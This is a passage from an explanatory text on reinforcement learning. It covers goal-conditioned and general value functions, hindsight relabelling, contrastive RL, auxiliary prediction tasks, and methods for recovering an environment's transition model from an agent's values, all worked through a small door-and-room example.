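A successor agent stores its rewards in a separate list, whereas a goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input along with its current state and doesn't store it. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained networks that take both inputs, each of which estimated values for many goals.

### A value for each goal

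The action value becomes Q(s,a,g), the expected return after taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Each goal has its own reward function. Schaul and colleagues point out that changing the goal changes only the rewards, so all goals share the same transitions.

At the fork, the goals could be "reach A" and "reach B". Suppose reaching the goal room gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the agent gets no reward anywhere else.

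| | Goal: reach A | Goal: reach B |
|---|---|---|
| Q(S,left,g) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Q(S,right,g) | 0 | 0.9 |

The goal-conditioned value function does not include the rewards of 10 and 5. Whoever uses the agent therefore has to decide which room is worth reaching, for example by comparing 0.9 × 10 with 0.9 × 5, and then supply that room as the goal.

So far these numbers match the successor table, so they distinguish the fork from the gamble and the twin just as it does. The two agents' numbers differ in the corridor that leads to the fork. A successor agent that always turned left at S had 0.81 for A and 0 for B in its row for going forward. The goal-conditioned values for going forward are 0.81 for both rooms, because each value assumes that the agent will take the best actions for reaching that room. If B becomes the better room, giving the agent the goal "reach B" is enough.

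The drawback is that the values for different goals can't be added together. Expected visits to A and B can be multiplied by their rewards and summed, but adding the two values of 0.81 would be a mistake because no single run from the corridor reaches both rooms. An agent that only knows how to reach one place at a time can't work out from these values how much reward it would collect along a route. The definition allows g to stand for any reward function, but in most of Schaul and colleagues' experiments the goals are places to reach.

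### Learning about goals the agent was not pursuing

Suppose the agent's goal is to reach B, but it goes left by mistake and ends up in A. It gets no reward, but it can still learn from the run how to reach A. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed storing each step of a run several times, with the original goal and with others, such as the state where the run ended, and recalculating the reward for each substituted goal. The trip through the left-hand door then keeps Q(S,left,B) at 0 and also moves Q(S,left,A) toward 0.9.

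Relabelling works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. It needs a learning rule, such as Q-learning, that can use actions chosen for another purpose, and a way to check whether a state meets a goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the idea on strings of zeros and ones. Each action flipped one digit, and the agent received −1 at every step until the string matched a target. With 40 digits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that learns only from its original goals would almost never see a success. A deep Q-network solved the task for strings of up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The researchers also used the method to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and the learned policies worked on a real arm.

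When outcomes depend on chance, relabelling can make the values too high. If the agent in the gamble stored each run only under the room it reached, every run stored under "reach A" would have ended in A. Q(S,left,A) would then rise to 0.9, although the correct value is 0.45 because left leads to A only half the time. Andrychowicz and colleagues also keep the original goals, which brings some of the failures back into the training data.

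### The contrastive version

In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train the network without rewards to recognise which states follow which actions. One encoder, φ, turns a state s and an action a into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, turns a possible goal g into a list of the same length. The inner product of the two lists is the score f(s,a,g).

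For each training example, the program picks a recorded move, such as going left at S, and a state that came later in the same run. It chooses at random how far ahead to look, with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, so that later states come up less often in line with the discount factor. This is a matching pair. The program then makes a mismatched pair by combining the same move with a later state from a random point in the record. Training raises the scores of matching pairs and lowers those of mismatched ones. With perfect training the score is

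f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g | s,a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g | s,a) is the chance that a later state sampled in this way is g, and p(g) is the base rate, meaning how often g turns up across all moves. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that p(g | s,a) is itself an action value for an agent rewarded for being at g. The agent trains a policy network to pick the action with the highest score for its goal. The base rate is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

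It does affect what an observer can learn from the score. Suppose an agent at the fork goes left and right equally often, and we count only what directly follows moves at S. A always follows left and follows half of all moves, so the score for left and A is log(1/0.5) = 0.69. In the gamble, A follows left half the time and follows a quarter of all moves, so the score is still log(0.5/0.25) = 0.69, even though the agent is half as likely to reach A.

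The score also changes with the agent's habits. If the agent at the original fork goes left nine times in ten, the score for left and A drops to log(1/0.9) = 0.11, while the score for right and B rises to log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Comparing scores across goals without correcting for how often the agent reaches each room would wrongly suggest that B is easier to reach, even though each door still leads to its room every time.

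Past goals can distort the choice of action as well, because p(g | s,a) is an average over all the goals the agent was pursuing when it collected the data. Suppose the corridor's side door now leads to B three times in ten. The agent has mostly had the goal "reach A", so it turned right at S on only one run in ten. In the data, the side door then led to B more often than going forward did. Given the goal "reach B", the agent therefore takes the side door, although going forward and turning right would get it there every time. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of training approximately improves the policy, or at least does little harm, if the program discards runs that would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been pursuing the goal it reached. Discarding these runs sometimes hurt performance in practice, so the main experiments skip this step.

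The method still did well. On a task where a robot arm moves an object from one bin to another, it was the only method that succeeded when the agent received the objects' positions. When the agent had only camera images, the method succeeded less than half the time, but the alternatives made no progress.

### Which encoder holds the environment?

With one encoder for goals and another for states and actions, it is tempting to think that the network has put the goal in one place and the facts in the other. But training constrains only the inner product, and many pairs of encoders give the same one. Here are two ways to produce the action values at the fork, before and after someone swaps the doors:

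| | Facts in the action code | Facts in the goal code |
|---|---|---|
| Code for going left | (0.9, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for going right | (0, 0.9) | (0, 1) |
| Code for goal A | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Code for goal B | (0, 1) | (0, 0.9) |
| What changes if the doors are swapped | Left becomes (0, 0.9), right becomes (0.9, 0) | A becomes (0, 0.9), B becomes (0.9, 0) |

Both networks have the same values and make the same choices. The goal codes are only labels in the left-hand column, while in the right-hand column the actions are labels and the code for A contains the fact that the left-hand door leads to A.

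Trained networks can lie anywhere in between. Schaul and colleagues split a table of values for a small grid world with deadly lava into one code for each state and one for each goal. When they plotted the codes, both sets showed the loop and the dead ends of the original layout. They also trained a network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, then gave it goals in the fourth. It scored 24%, where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is optimal. The network had seen the fourth room's states, though never as goals, and it could transfer some of what it had learned because its two encoders shared features.

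### What a goal code keeps

Some researchers deliberately build facts about the environment into the goal code. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its distance in time from every state. At the fork, the code for A would be 1 step from S, 0 from A and infinity from B. They prove that this list, together with the current state, is enough to choose an optimal action. They also prove that two observations have the same code if they differ only in noise that doesn't affect how to get anywhere. For example, if daylight never affects the agent's movements, photographs of room A by day and by night have the same code, so an operator could not later use it to ask for a picture of the room in daylight.

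A full list of distances is impractical, so Park and colleagues train a value function as an inner product and give its encoding of the goal to a separate policy. Across 13 simulated robot tasks, policies given this encoding averaged 41% success, compared with 34% for policies given the original goal.

It is less clear whether a policy uses the distances in the code. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, computed the exact distances for several mazes. Average success over five tasks was 48% with codes built from these distances and 51% with learned codes. They then added noise to the codes for one large maze until the order of distant goals was partly reversed. Success fell by about 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the learning algorithm, and neither drop was statistically significant. Giving the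 policy a better encoding of the agent's own position raised success in the same maze from 32% to 84%.

The most likely explanation is that the policy needed the goal code mainly to tell goals apart, and had learned the maze's layout elsewhere in its weights. That may not hold outside mazes. Sakib and colleagues tested only navigation, but some of the largest gains Park and colleagues reported were for robot arms moving cubes, where success with two cubes rose from 35% to 60%.

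A goal code can also lose information the agent needs to choose an action. From S, the best available value is 0.9 whether the goal is A or B. An encoder trained only to predict state values could therefore give both goals the same code, and a policy that received only this code could not select the right door for each goal. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that a code can preserve every state value and still merge goals that require different actions. The paper's example is a number line with one goal a step to the left and another a step to the right.

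Action values would distinguish goals A and B, since going left is worth 0.9 for A and 0 for B. But a popular kind of agent, in which one network sets nearby subgoals for another, learns its goal codes from state values. When Hyeon and colleagues instead trained the codes together with the policy, success rose from 1% to 28% on a task with four cubes and from 5% to 53% on a cube task with camera images.

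### Very deep networks

How much of the environment reaches the values also depends on the size of the network. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, applied the contrastive method with far more layers than usual. Performance was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that a simulated robot spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
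| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze that first leads away from the goal | 11.4 | 286 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid continued to improve with up to 1,024 layers.

The researchers plotted the values for the maze where the route first leads away from the goal. Both networks had learned to score later states above random ones, but the 4-layer network's values seemed to follow straight-line distance and were high near the start, even though a wall blocked the direct path. The 64-layer network's values followed the route around the wall.

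The deeper networks could also combine short trips into longer ones. In another maze, Wang and colleagues trained agents only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, and the 64-layer agents sometimes reached a goal about 6 units away. The researchers deepened both encoders together, so we can't tell from these results which one contained the layout. Depth helped little with learning rules like Q-learning, and it often made agents worse when they learned from a fixed set of recorded runs.

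### One goal at a time

With g fixed, Q(s,a,g) is an ordinary action value, so an agent that relies on it fails the test with swapped links, as the successor agent did. Given the goal X, the agent still goes left and ends up in Y. It can adopt a new goal at once, but it can't make full use of a new fact about the environment until its values at S change too. However, an observer who knows the rewards for many goals can use the values for those goals to narrow down the possible transitions far more than a single table would allow.

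Supplying a goal doesn't guarantee that the agent pursues it, either. If A was behind the left-hand door throughout training, "reach A" and "go through the left-hand door" always required the same move. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a "proxy-distinguishing" shift as a change from training situations where the true goal and a proxy goal mostly favor the same behavior to later ones where they mostly favor different behavior. Swapping the doors is such a change. If the agent then goes left when asked to reach A, we can't tell from that choice whether its information about A is outdated or it learned to treat the request as an instruction to go left.

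Experiments have found evidence of substitute goals in agents with no goal input. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and some of these agents were trained on one object and then a different one. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents tended to favour objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. A goal-conditioned agent given a picture of a red cross might likewise head for a black one if colour had never mattered in its training, though Brown and Young didn't test this.

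Relabelling can also weaken the influence of the goal input. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that when the substituted goals came from further ahead in a run, the trained policies became less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state. A distant goal often makes little difference to the next action, because routes to many distant goals start the same way. Policies trained by imitation on distant goals did much worse even when a perfect planner gave them a series of nearby ones. Reinforcement learning reduced the damage, but sensitivity still shifted from the goal to the state. A policy that ignored g completely would be an ordinary policy, and would go wherever training had made it most likely to go, whatever the goal.

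## Can a value function hold facts alone?

A goal-conditioned value function handles many goals, but each of its values still measures progress toward something a user might ask for. The calculation behind these values can add up any signal over time, such as a battery voltage or a count of visits to room A, whether or not anyone wants more of it. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) called the result a general value function in *Horde*.

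### Cumulant, policy and continuation

Three choices define a general value function. The cumulant c is the signal to add up. The policy says how the agent will behave in the meantime. The continuation γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from state to state, and it sets how much the future still counts once the agent arrives there. The prediction for an action in a state is the average of

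c₀ + γ₁c₁ + γ₁γ₂c₂ + …

where c₁ and γ₁ are the cumulant and the continuation one step from now, and so on. With the reward as cumulant and a constant γ, this is an ordinary action value. A continuation of 0 stops the sum without stopping the run. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a racer's spouse, who may care less about when the race ends than about when the racer gets home for dinner. To predict how many more moves a game will last, one uses a cumulant of 1 per move and a continuation of 1 until the game is over.

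At the fork, let the cumulant be 1 for each step the agent takes in room A and 0 for every other step. The predictions for going left are then:

| Environment | Q(S,left) | A as cumulant, continuation 0.9 | A as cumulant, continuation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gamble | 9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Twin | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With a continuation of 0.9, these are the entries for A in the successor table, which is a set of general value functions, one for each state. With a continuation of 1, the prediction is the probability of passing through A.

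The learning rule is the same as for ordinary action values, except that the cumulant replaces the reward. The agent can learn the 0.9 while choosing doors by coin toss or while collecting rewards in room B. If the reward for leaving A drops to 0, the 0.9 does not change and is still correct.

### Thousands of predictions on one robot

Horde is a collection of small learners, called demons, that run in parallel on one stream of experience. Each demon learns one general value function. Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, magnetic fields, nearby obstacles and the state of its own motors.

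The experiments in the 2011 paper were small. One demon predicted how many time steps the robot would take to reach an obstacle. In a separate run, another predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop, and its predictions adapted when the researchers moved the robot from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor. The largest reported run had eight demons, each learning to maximise a different sensor reading. Sutton and colleagues mention running thousands of demons at once but do not report how well those learned.

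Two companion papers reported those results. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) had the robot learn 2,160 predictions at once while it followed the wall of a two-metre pen. The predictions covered 53 sensors and 487 features computed from them, each over four timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. A lamp stood at one side of the pen, and after a few hours the prediction for a light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the robot had passed it. Most of the learning took half an hour.

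All of these predictions assumed the wall-following policy. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) instead had the robot move at random while it learned to predict what would happen under five other policies, such as always driving forward. Predicting 53 sensors over three timescales for each policy gave 795 predictions. A step forward updated only the 159 predictions about driving forward. To check the predictions, the researchers interrupted the robot every few seconds and made it follow one of the five policies for a while. They later scaled up to a thousand policies.

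### Can knowledge consist of predictions?

Sutton and colleagues had a larger aim than robot safety. Sutton had proposed in 2009 that a sufficiently large and varied set of predictions could represent all knowledge of the world. A general value function's cumulant, policy and continuation determine its exact correct value, so an agent's estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches that value. The agent can check its estimate against its own sensor data, without human labels. Predictions can also build on each other. One demon could learn "near an obstacle" as the chance of a bump within a few seconds of random movement, and another could then predict whether following the wall to its end will bring the robot near an obstacle.

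Animals seem to learn predictions that have no immediate use. Modayil and colleagues cite experiments on sensory preconditioning, in which animals learn that one neutral stimulus follows another. The learning doesn't show in their behaviour until an experimenter pairs one of the stimuli with a reward or punishment.

However, an accurate prediction may still be useless. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) compared two estimates of the future elbow angle of a robotic arm. One rose before the angle did. The other had a smaller error, but it only followed the angle as it changed, so it predicted nothing.

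Suppose a robot touches a wall for 10 consecutive steps in every 100. A forecast that repeats the last reading is wrong only twice per 100 steps, when contact begins and when it ends. A forecast that predicts every contact but gives three false alarms per 100 steps is wrong more often, although it is the only one of the two that could help the robot avoid the wall.

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a Good Prediction?*, compared two agents in a walled pen in Minecraft. One agent predicted from the screen image whether it would touch something if it reached out. The second made the same prediction from a single constant input, so its prediction could only drift up during contact and down afterwards. The second agent had lower error on a standard measure. But when each agent used its touch prediction to learn whether there was a wall to its left or right, the second predicted a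 wall on its left even while turning away from it. Kearney and colleagues could tell the two agents apart from their learned weights and step sizes instead of their error, though they tried this only in that one simple pen.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that learn which states to treat as one. An agent that chooses a grouping by its predictive score can prefer one that merges two states with different best actions. Acting on that grouping never produces the data that would reveal the mistake, so the agent's losses keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes. An agent that chooses the grouping by how well it fits action values avoids this.

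A user can also misread an accurate prediction. The 0.9 for room A, like an entry in the successor table, doesn't show whether the visit is delayed or uncertain. In *Making Meaning*, Kearney and Oxton (2019) go further. They use Charles Peirce's theory of signs to argue that a prediction has no meaning apart from a process that interprets it. For example, smoke means a campsite to one observer and a forest fire to another. They add that a robot can't tell from its bump predictions that the wall it has just hit is the one it hit a hundred steps ago.

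These are good reasons not to equate low error with knowledge. They don't rule out a purely factual value function, because even a useless forecast is a prediction that can be wrong.

### Forecasts that nobody maximises

Some recent value functions involve no agent, so there are no actions to choose and no policy is needed. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) use them to forecast when machines will break down, in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*. If the cumulant is 1 for each operating cycle and the continuation is 1 until failure, the value is the expected number of cycles left. If the cumulant is instead 1 only for a certain kind of failure, the value is the probability that the machine will fail that way.

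The value-function method can learn from fragments of a record because each prediction only has to agree with the next one. Yan and colleagues cut records of NASA's simulated jet engines into anonymous fragments and trained a network on a tenth of them. Its average error was 23–26% of an engine's lifetime, depending on the dataset. The same network trained in the usual way could use only the fragments that ended in a failure, and its error was 41–65%. With complete records, the gap was much smaller. The researchers chose their settings partly by error on the test engines, so all these figures may be optimistic.

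A decision can use a forecast without the forecast itself containing a goal. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the Critterbot could use its predictions of impact and stopping times to adjust how it drives. A robot built to avoid collisions would brake as soon as the predicted time to impact fell to the time it needed to stop. A robot built to ram walls could use the same two predictions to avoid braking too soon. The goal is in the rule that compares the predictions, and engineers usually write that rule. Kearney and Pilarski note that in bionic limbs and laser welding, people specify by hand both what the system predicts and how it uses the predictions.

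### Predictions that shape shared features

Most deep agents compute their outputs from shared layers of features. An auxiliary task adds an output that is trained to predict something other than the main reward, so that its errors help train those layers. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the combined training error as L = L_RL + βL_aux, where β is the weight of the auxiliary task. The added output plays no part in choosing actions, and engineers can delete it after training.

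Suppose the left-hand door led to room A or room C at random, and leaving either room gave a reward of 10. An agent trained only on reward could treat the two rooms as one. Adding an auxiliary prediction with A as its cumulant would push the shared layers to tell the rooms apart. If C later stopped giving a reward, the agent could lower its estimate for C without also lowering its estimate for A.

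*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) shows that the choice of auxiliary target affects what information a network encodes. The researchers trained a network to predict its own encoding of the next image, with up to eight objects in each image. With reward as the auxiliary target, the encodings fell into nine clusters, one for each possible number of objects, and a decoder couldn't recover the objects' shape, colour or position. With a fixed random function of the image as the target, the decoder recovered the positions and some of the colours and shapes. Without an auxiliary target, all encodings collapsed into one cluster.

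According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), predicting random features of observations improves an agent's own features even when training on the main task doesn't update them. Some designers instead choose prediction targets they expect to matter. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent learns to predict its teammates' movements and future rewards, so that its hidden state keeps information about them.

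In these systems the auxiliary output is a description, and the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. Learning to produce it affects behaviour only by shaping the network's features. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) is a more unusual case because it gives each extra task its own reward and policy. One such task rewards changing the pixels on the screen. The network learns how to earn these rewards, but the agent acts on the policy for its main task.

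*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of methods for agents built on language models. Some train the policy to predict observations as an auxiliary target, and others, such as WebDreamer, use predictions to select an action. The same prediction of the next web page could be used for either purpose.

### When the prediction becomes the thing to maximise

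In another of the Horde experiments, the cumulant was the reading of the robot's front light sensor. A demon learned from about eight and a half hours of random driving, with its predictions calculated as if the robot would next take the action with the highest prediction. The researchers then placed the robot facing away from a lamp and let the demon control it. The robot typically turned at once and drove to the light.

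Modayil and colleagues' wall-following robot also predicted a discounted sum of light readings. For both robots, the learning rule would lower the prediction if the readings turned out dimmer than predicted. But the prediction did not affect where the wall-follower went, whereas the light-seeker went wherever its prediction was highest. Sutton and colleagues describe the knowledge in prediction demons as "declarative facts" and say that control demons, such as the light-seeker, represent how to achieve goals, but they define accuracy the same way for both.

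At the fork, the only difference is how the prediction is used. The prediction of A is 0.9 for going left and 0 for going right under every policy. An engineer can record these numbers or train shared features on them without making an agent seek out A, but an agent built to take the action with the larger number will seek it out.

In the corridor leading to the fork, how the prediction is used also changes its value. The prediction of A for going forward is 0.405 if the agent tosses a coin at S, 0.81 if it maximises visits to A, and 0 if it avoids A. All three are accurate and come from the same formula, but maximising a cumulant changes the policy that the prediction is based on. Something similar could happen with Yan's engines. If an airline serviced every engine whose forecast fell below 20 flights, the old forecasts would no longer be right for its engines, because they were based on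 nobody intervening.

### Whose questions are they?

Somebody had to choose room A as the cumulant, presumably because A mattered to them, but that alone doesn't make the prediction a directive. People ask how far the nearest pharmacy is because they want medicine, but the answer "two kilometres" is true or false whatever they want. An interest can explain why an agent has one prediction rather than another without affecting what would make that prediction wrong.

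Interests can still affect the number itself in two ways. First, a cumulant can weight outcomes by how much someone wants them. With the original rewards as weights, the prediction for going left is 9 again, which merges the layout with the rewards. Second, the policy can come from a goal. In Sutton and colleagues' system, a prediction demon can predict what would happen if the robot followed a control demon's policy, so the correct answer can change when learning changes the control demon's policy. White's predictions about always driving forward avoid both problems because they are about a single sensor and the policy is the same whatever the robot's goal.

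The facts are harder to separate from the interest when a program chooses the questions. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes methods that adjust an agent's auxiliary general value functions so that learning them helps the agent with its main objective. In DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) went further and gave agents extra predictions with no set meaning. A second network, trained across a large population of agents to improve their performance, determined how the agents updated these predictions and their policies.

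The resulting learning rule matched or beat leading hand-designed ones on several benchmarks. Oh and colleagues found that its predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how undecided the agent's policy would soon be. These are matters of fact, but nobody had specified a cumulant for the predictions to match. Training kept the predictions because they helped agents get more reward, so there is less reason to call them purely descriptive than there is for the 0.9.

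## When can the environment be recovered from an agent's values or choices?

A prediction of visits to A is enough by itself to describe the environment. Ordinary action values can also reveal where the doors lead, but only to an observer who already knows the rewards. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how any two of environment, goal and policy help to determine the third. Planning finds a policy from a transition model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a transition model. The paper adds the remaining case, inferring the transition model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has the agent's action values can use those in place of the policy.

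These inferences don't always give a single answer. Richens and colleagues point out that, even with known transitions, an observer can fully determine the reward only by seeing the best policy for each of several environments. Recovering the transitions usually requires several goals, for much the same reason.

### Running the Bellman equation backwards

Suppose an observer at the fork has the agent's whole table and knows that γ is 0.9 and that going through a door gives no reward. The Bellman equation for going left is then 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (value of the next state), so the next state must be worth 9/0.9 = 10. In the table, S is worth 9, A is worth 10 and B is worth 5, so left leads to A. For going right, the next state must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5, so right leads to B. The model with swapped doors no longer fits, because it matches the table only if going left gives a reward of 4.5 and going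 right gives −4.5.

Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, writes the general rule as

s′ = V⁻¹( (Q(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ )

where V⁻¹ means looking up the state that has the value in brackets. The values can come from any policy, not only the best one. The method assumes that each action always leads to the same next state, that the observer knows the rewards and the discount factor, and that no two states have the same value.

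A trained agent's values are approximate, so the gaps between state values have to be large enough relative to the errors. Adamczyk proves that if every two state values differ by more than δ, and every action value is within ε of the correct one, the observer can identify the next state whenever ε < δ/(2/γ + 2). The closest values at the fork are the 9 for S and the 10 for A, so the method tolerates errors of up to about 0.24. In a small test with nearly exact values, the method found the right next state for every state and action. Tests with less accurate values, on 20 sets of rewards with similar gaps, agreed with the bound.

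For continuous states, such as positions along a corridor, the values of any two states must differ by more than L times the distance between them. The error in the recovered state is then less than (1 + γ)ε/(γL). If the value changes by at least 2 per metre, γ is 0.9 and the action values are accurate to 0.1, the recovered position is within about 11 centimetres of the true one. A value function without sudden jumps cannot meet this condition on a floor plan, because it always gives some different places the same value, just as different points on a hill can have the same height.

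Ties are a problem in small environments too. If the building also has a room C that gives a reward of 10, then A and C are both worth 10, and the observer can't tell which one is behind the left-hand door. A second goal can break the tie. Suppose the agent has also learned values for a task in which only leaving A gives a reward of 10. On that task A is worth 10 and C is worth 0, so if Q(S,left) is again 9, the left-hand door leads to A. Adamczyk suggests keeping only the states that fit every available value function, or ruling out states too far away to reach in one step.

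### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues turn the inversion into a training method called P-learning. Where Q-learning adjusts the values to fit the environment, P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition model P until it satisfies the Bellman equation as nearly as possible. For a goal g, let m_g(s′) be what it is worth to arrive in s′, which is any reward for arriving plus γ times the value of s′. P-learning minimises the average, over states, actions and goals, of

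½ [ Σ P(s′ | s,a) m_g(s′) − Q_g(s,a) ]²

The method needs the reward function and the policy as well as the values, because m depends on all three. It doesn't need new data from the environment.

In a small environment, each goal gives one linear equation for the probabilities of the next states. For a given state and action, the equations together are MP = Q, where M has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state. Letcher and colleagues prove that P-learning, starting from a guess P₀ and with small enough steps, converges to

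P = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here M⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix, and I is the identity matrix. The first term contains what the values determine, and the second contains what remains of the initial guess. The second term is zero when no column of M is a weighted sum of the others.

Suppose the observer thinks that left could lead to A, B or C and has values only for the original goal, under which arriving in these rooms is worth 9, 4.5 and 9 respectively. Starting from a probability of 1/3 for each room, P-learning ends with 0.41, 0.37 and 0.41. These numbers reproduce the action value of 9, but they add up to 1.19, so they can't be probabilities. A version of the method that allows only valid probabilities would end with 0.5 for A and 0.5 for C, although left always leads to A. With the second goal, arriving is worth 9 in A and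 0 in B or C. Since the action value is 9, the probability of A must be 1.

### How many goals are enough?

Letcher and colleagues prove that if each action has only one possible outcome in each state, a single goal is enough to recover the environment for almost all reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that two states have exactly the same value is zero. But people usually choose simpler rewards. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a cell's value depends only on its distance from the exit, so all cells at the same distance have the same value.

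When outcomes depend on chance, the observer has to recover probabilities as well as destinations. In the gamble, leaving A gives 20, and arriving in A is worth 18, arriving in B is worth 4.5 and arriving in the empty room is worth 0. Going left has a value of 9. If the observer knows that left leads only to A or the empty room, then 18p = 9, where p is the probability of reaching A, so p is 0.5. Without that knowledge, left could also lead to A a third of the time and to B two thirds of the time, since 6 + 3 = 9.

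In general, the observer needs at least as many goals as there are states. A set with one goal for reaching each state is enough, apart from rare coincidences. Letcher and colleagues give a three-state example of such a coincidence, where the method fails if γ is exactly 1/√2 but works for every other discount factor. Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to at most N states. For almost all rewards, N − 1 goals suffice if the observer knows which states each action can lead to, and 2N − 1 suffice if not. For the gamble, where N = 2, this means one goal or three, respectively.

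Adamczyk suggested combining values for different policies or discount factors as well as different rewards. Letcher and colleagues prove that different policies and discount factors can't always replace extra rewards. For example, a door might lead at random to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave, which give rewards of 0, 5 and 10 at every step. The average reward is 5 per step if all three rooms are equally likely, and also if the door leads half the time to the first room and half the time to the last. The policy makes no difference once the agent is inside, and changing γ multiplies the value of all three rooms by the same factor, so both sets of probabilities give the door the same action value under every policy and discount factor. A second task that gave a reward only in the middle room would distinguish them.

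When states are continuous and outcomes are deterministic, goals that cover the whole space are enough to recover the environment. If outcomes are random instead, the proofs apply only to an agent that follows the same policy for every goal. Letcher and colleagues expect the result to hold for ordinary goal-conditioned agents too, but leave this unproven.

### Extracting models from trained agents

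The researchers trained deep Q-learning agents on three versions of FourRooms, a grid of 68 cells divided into four rooms, then extracted a transition model from each agent's values.

| Version | What happens when the agent moves | Goals that were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | It goes one cell in the chosen direction | 1 |
| Windy | It goes in the chosen direction half the time, and a quarter of the time to each side | 4 |
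| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, but four cells send it to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 |

The researchers tested the models by using them to plan routes for two tasks the agents had not trained on, including one with cells to avoid. The resulting policies were optimal in the deterministic version, within about 1% of optimal in the windy one and within about 0.1% in the teleporting one. The teleporting result is surprising because the experiment used only 20 goals, while the general theory guarantees success in that version only with 68.

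Some of this success depended on help from the researchers. In the deterministic version, they subtracted a different random number from the reward for each cell, which rules out ties. The one-goal result therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary maze with a reward only at the exit. In the windy version, they gave the extractor the constraint that each move ends in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, which reduced the number of unknown probabilities for each move from 68 to 5.

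Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its agent trained on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. The learned values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This may be because the extractor only needs the values to be consistent with each other, even if they are wrong. If every learned value at the fork were half its correct size, Q(S,left) would be 4.5 and A would be worth 5. Since 4.5/0.9 = 5, the observer would still conclude that left leads to A.

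The form of the model probably helped too. The extractor's network predicted the next state as the current state plus a change, which started out very small. An arm moves only a little in one time step, so this network would have had a fairly low error before it learned anything from the agent. But policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three new goals, and a model in which nothing moves would be useless for planning. One of the new goals was to reach a particular joint velocity, although the agent's own goals involved only position.

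Across 42 network sizes, agents that earned higher returns also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. The extractor was the same each time, so its built-in assumptions can't explain this pattern.

In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed in a valley to get up a hill. An agent trained with four positions as goals yielded a model with an error of 0.0067, which was again good enough to plan for new goals. The researchers also trained a second agent with four velocities as goals. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But it also means the two models made nearly the same mistakes. Since the goals differed, these mistakes must come from something else the two cases shared, which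 could be the agents' training or the extractor. Extracting the models with a different kind of network would help show which.

The extractor needs to know the rewards. Adding more goals wouldn't remove this need, because an observer could invent rewards for each goal to fit a false model, as with the swapped doors. But the rewards alone don't reveal where any door leads, so that information must come from the agent's values.

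### Recovering the environment from choices

Richens and colleagues use only the agent's choices. Their agent accepts goals with several stages, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault. For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it can see which state it is in.

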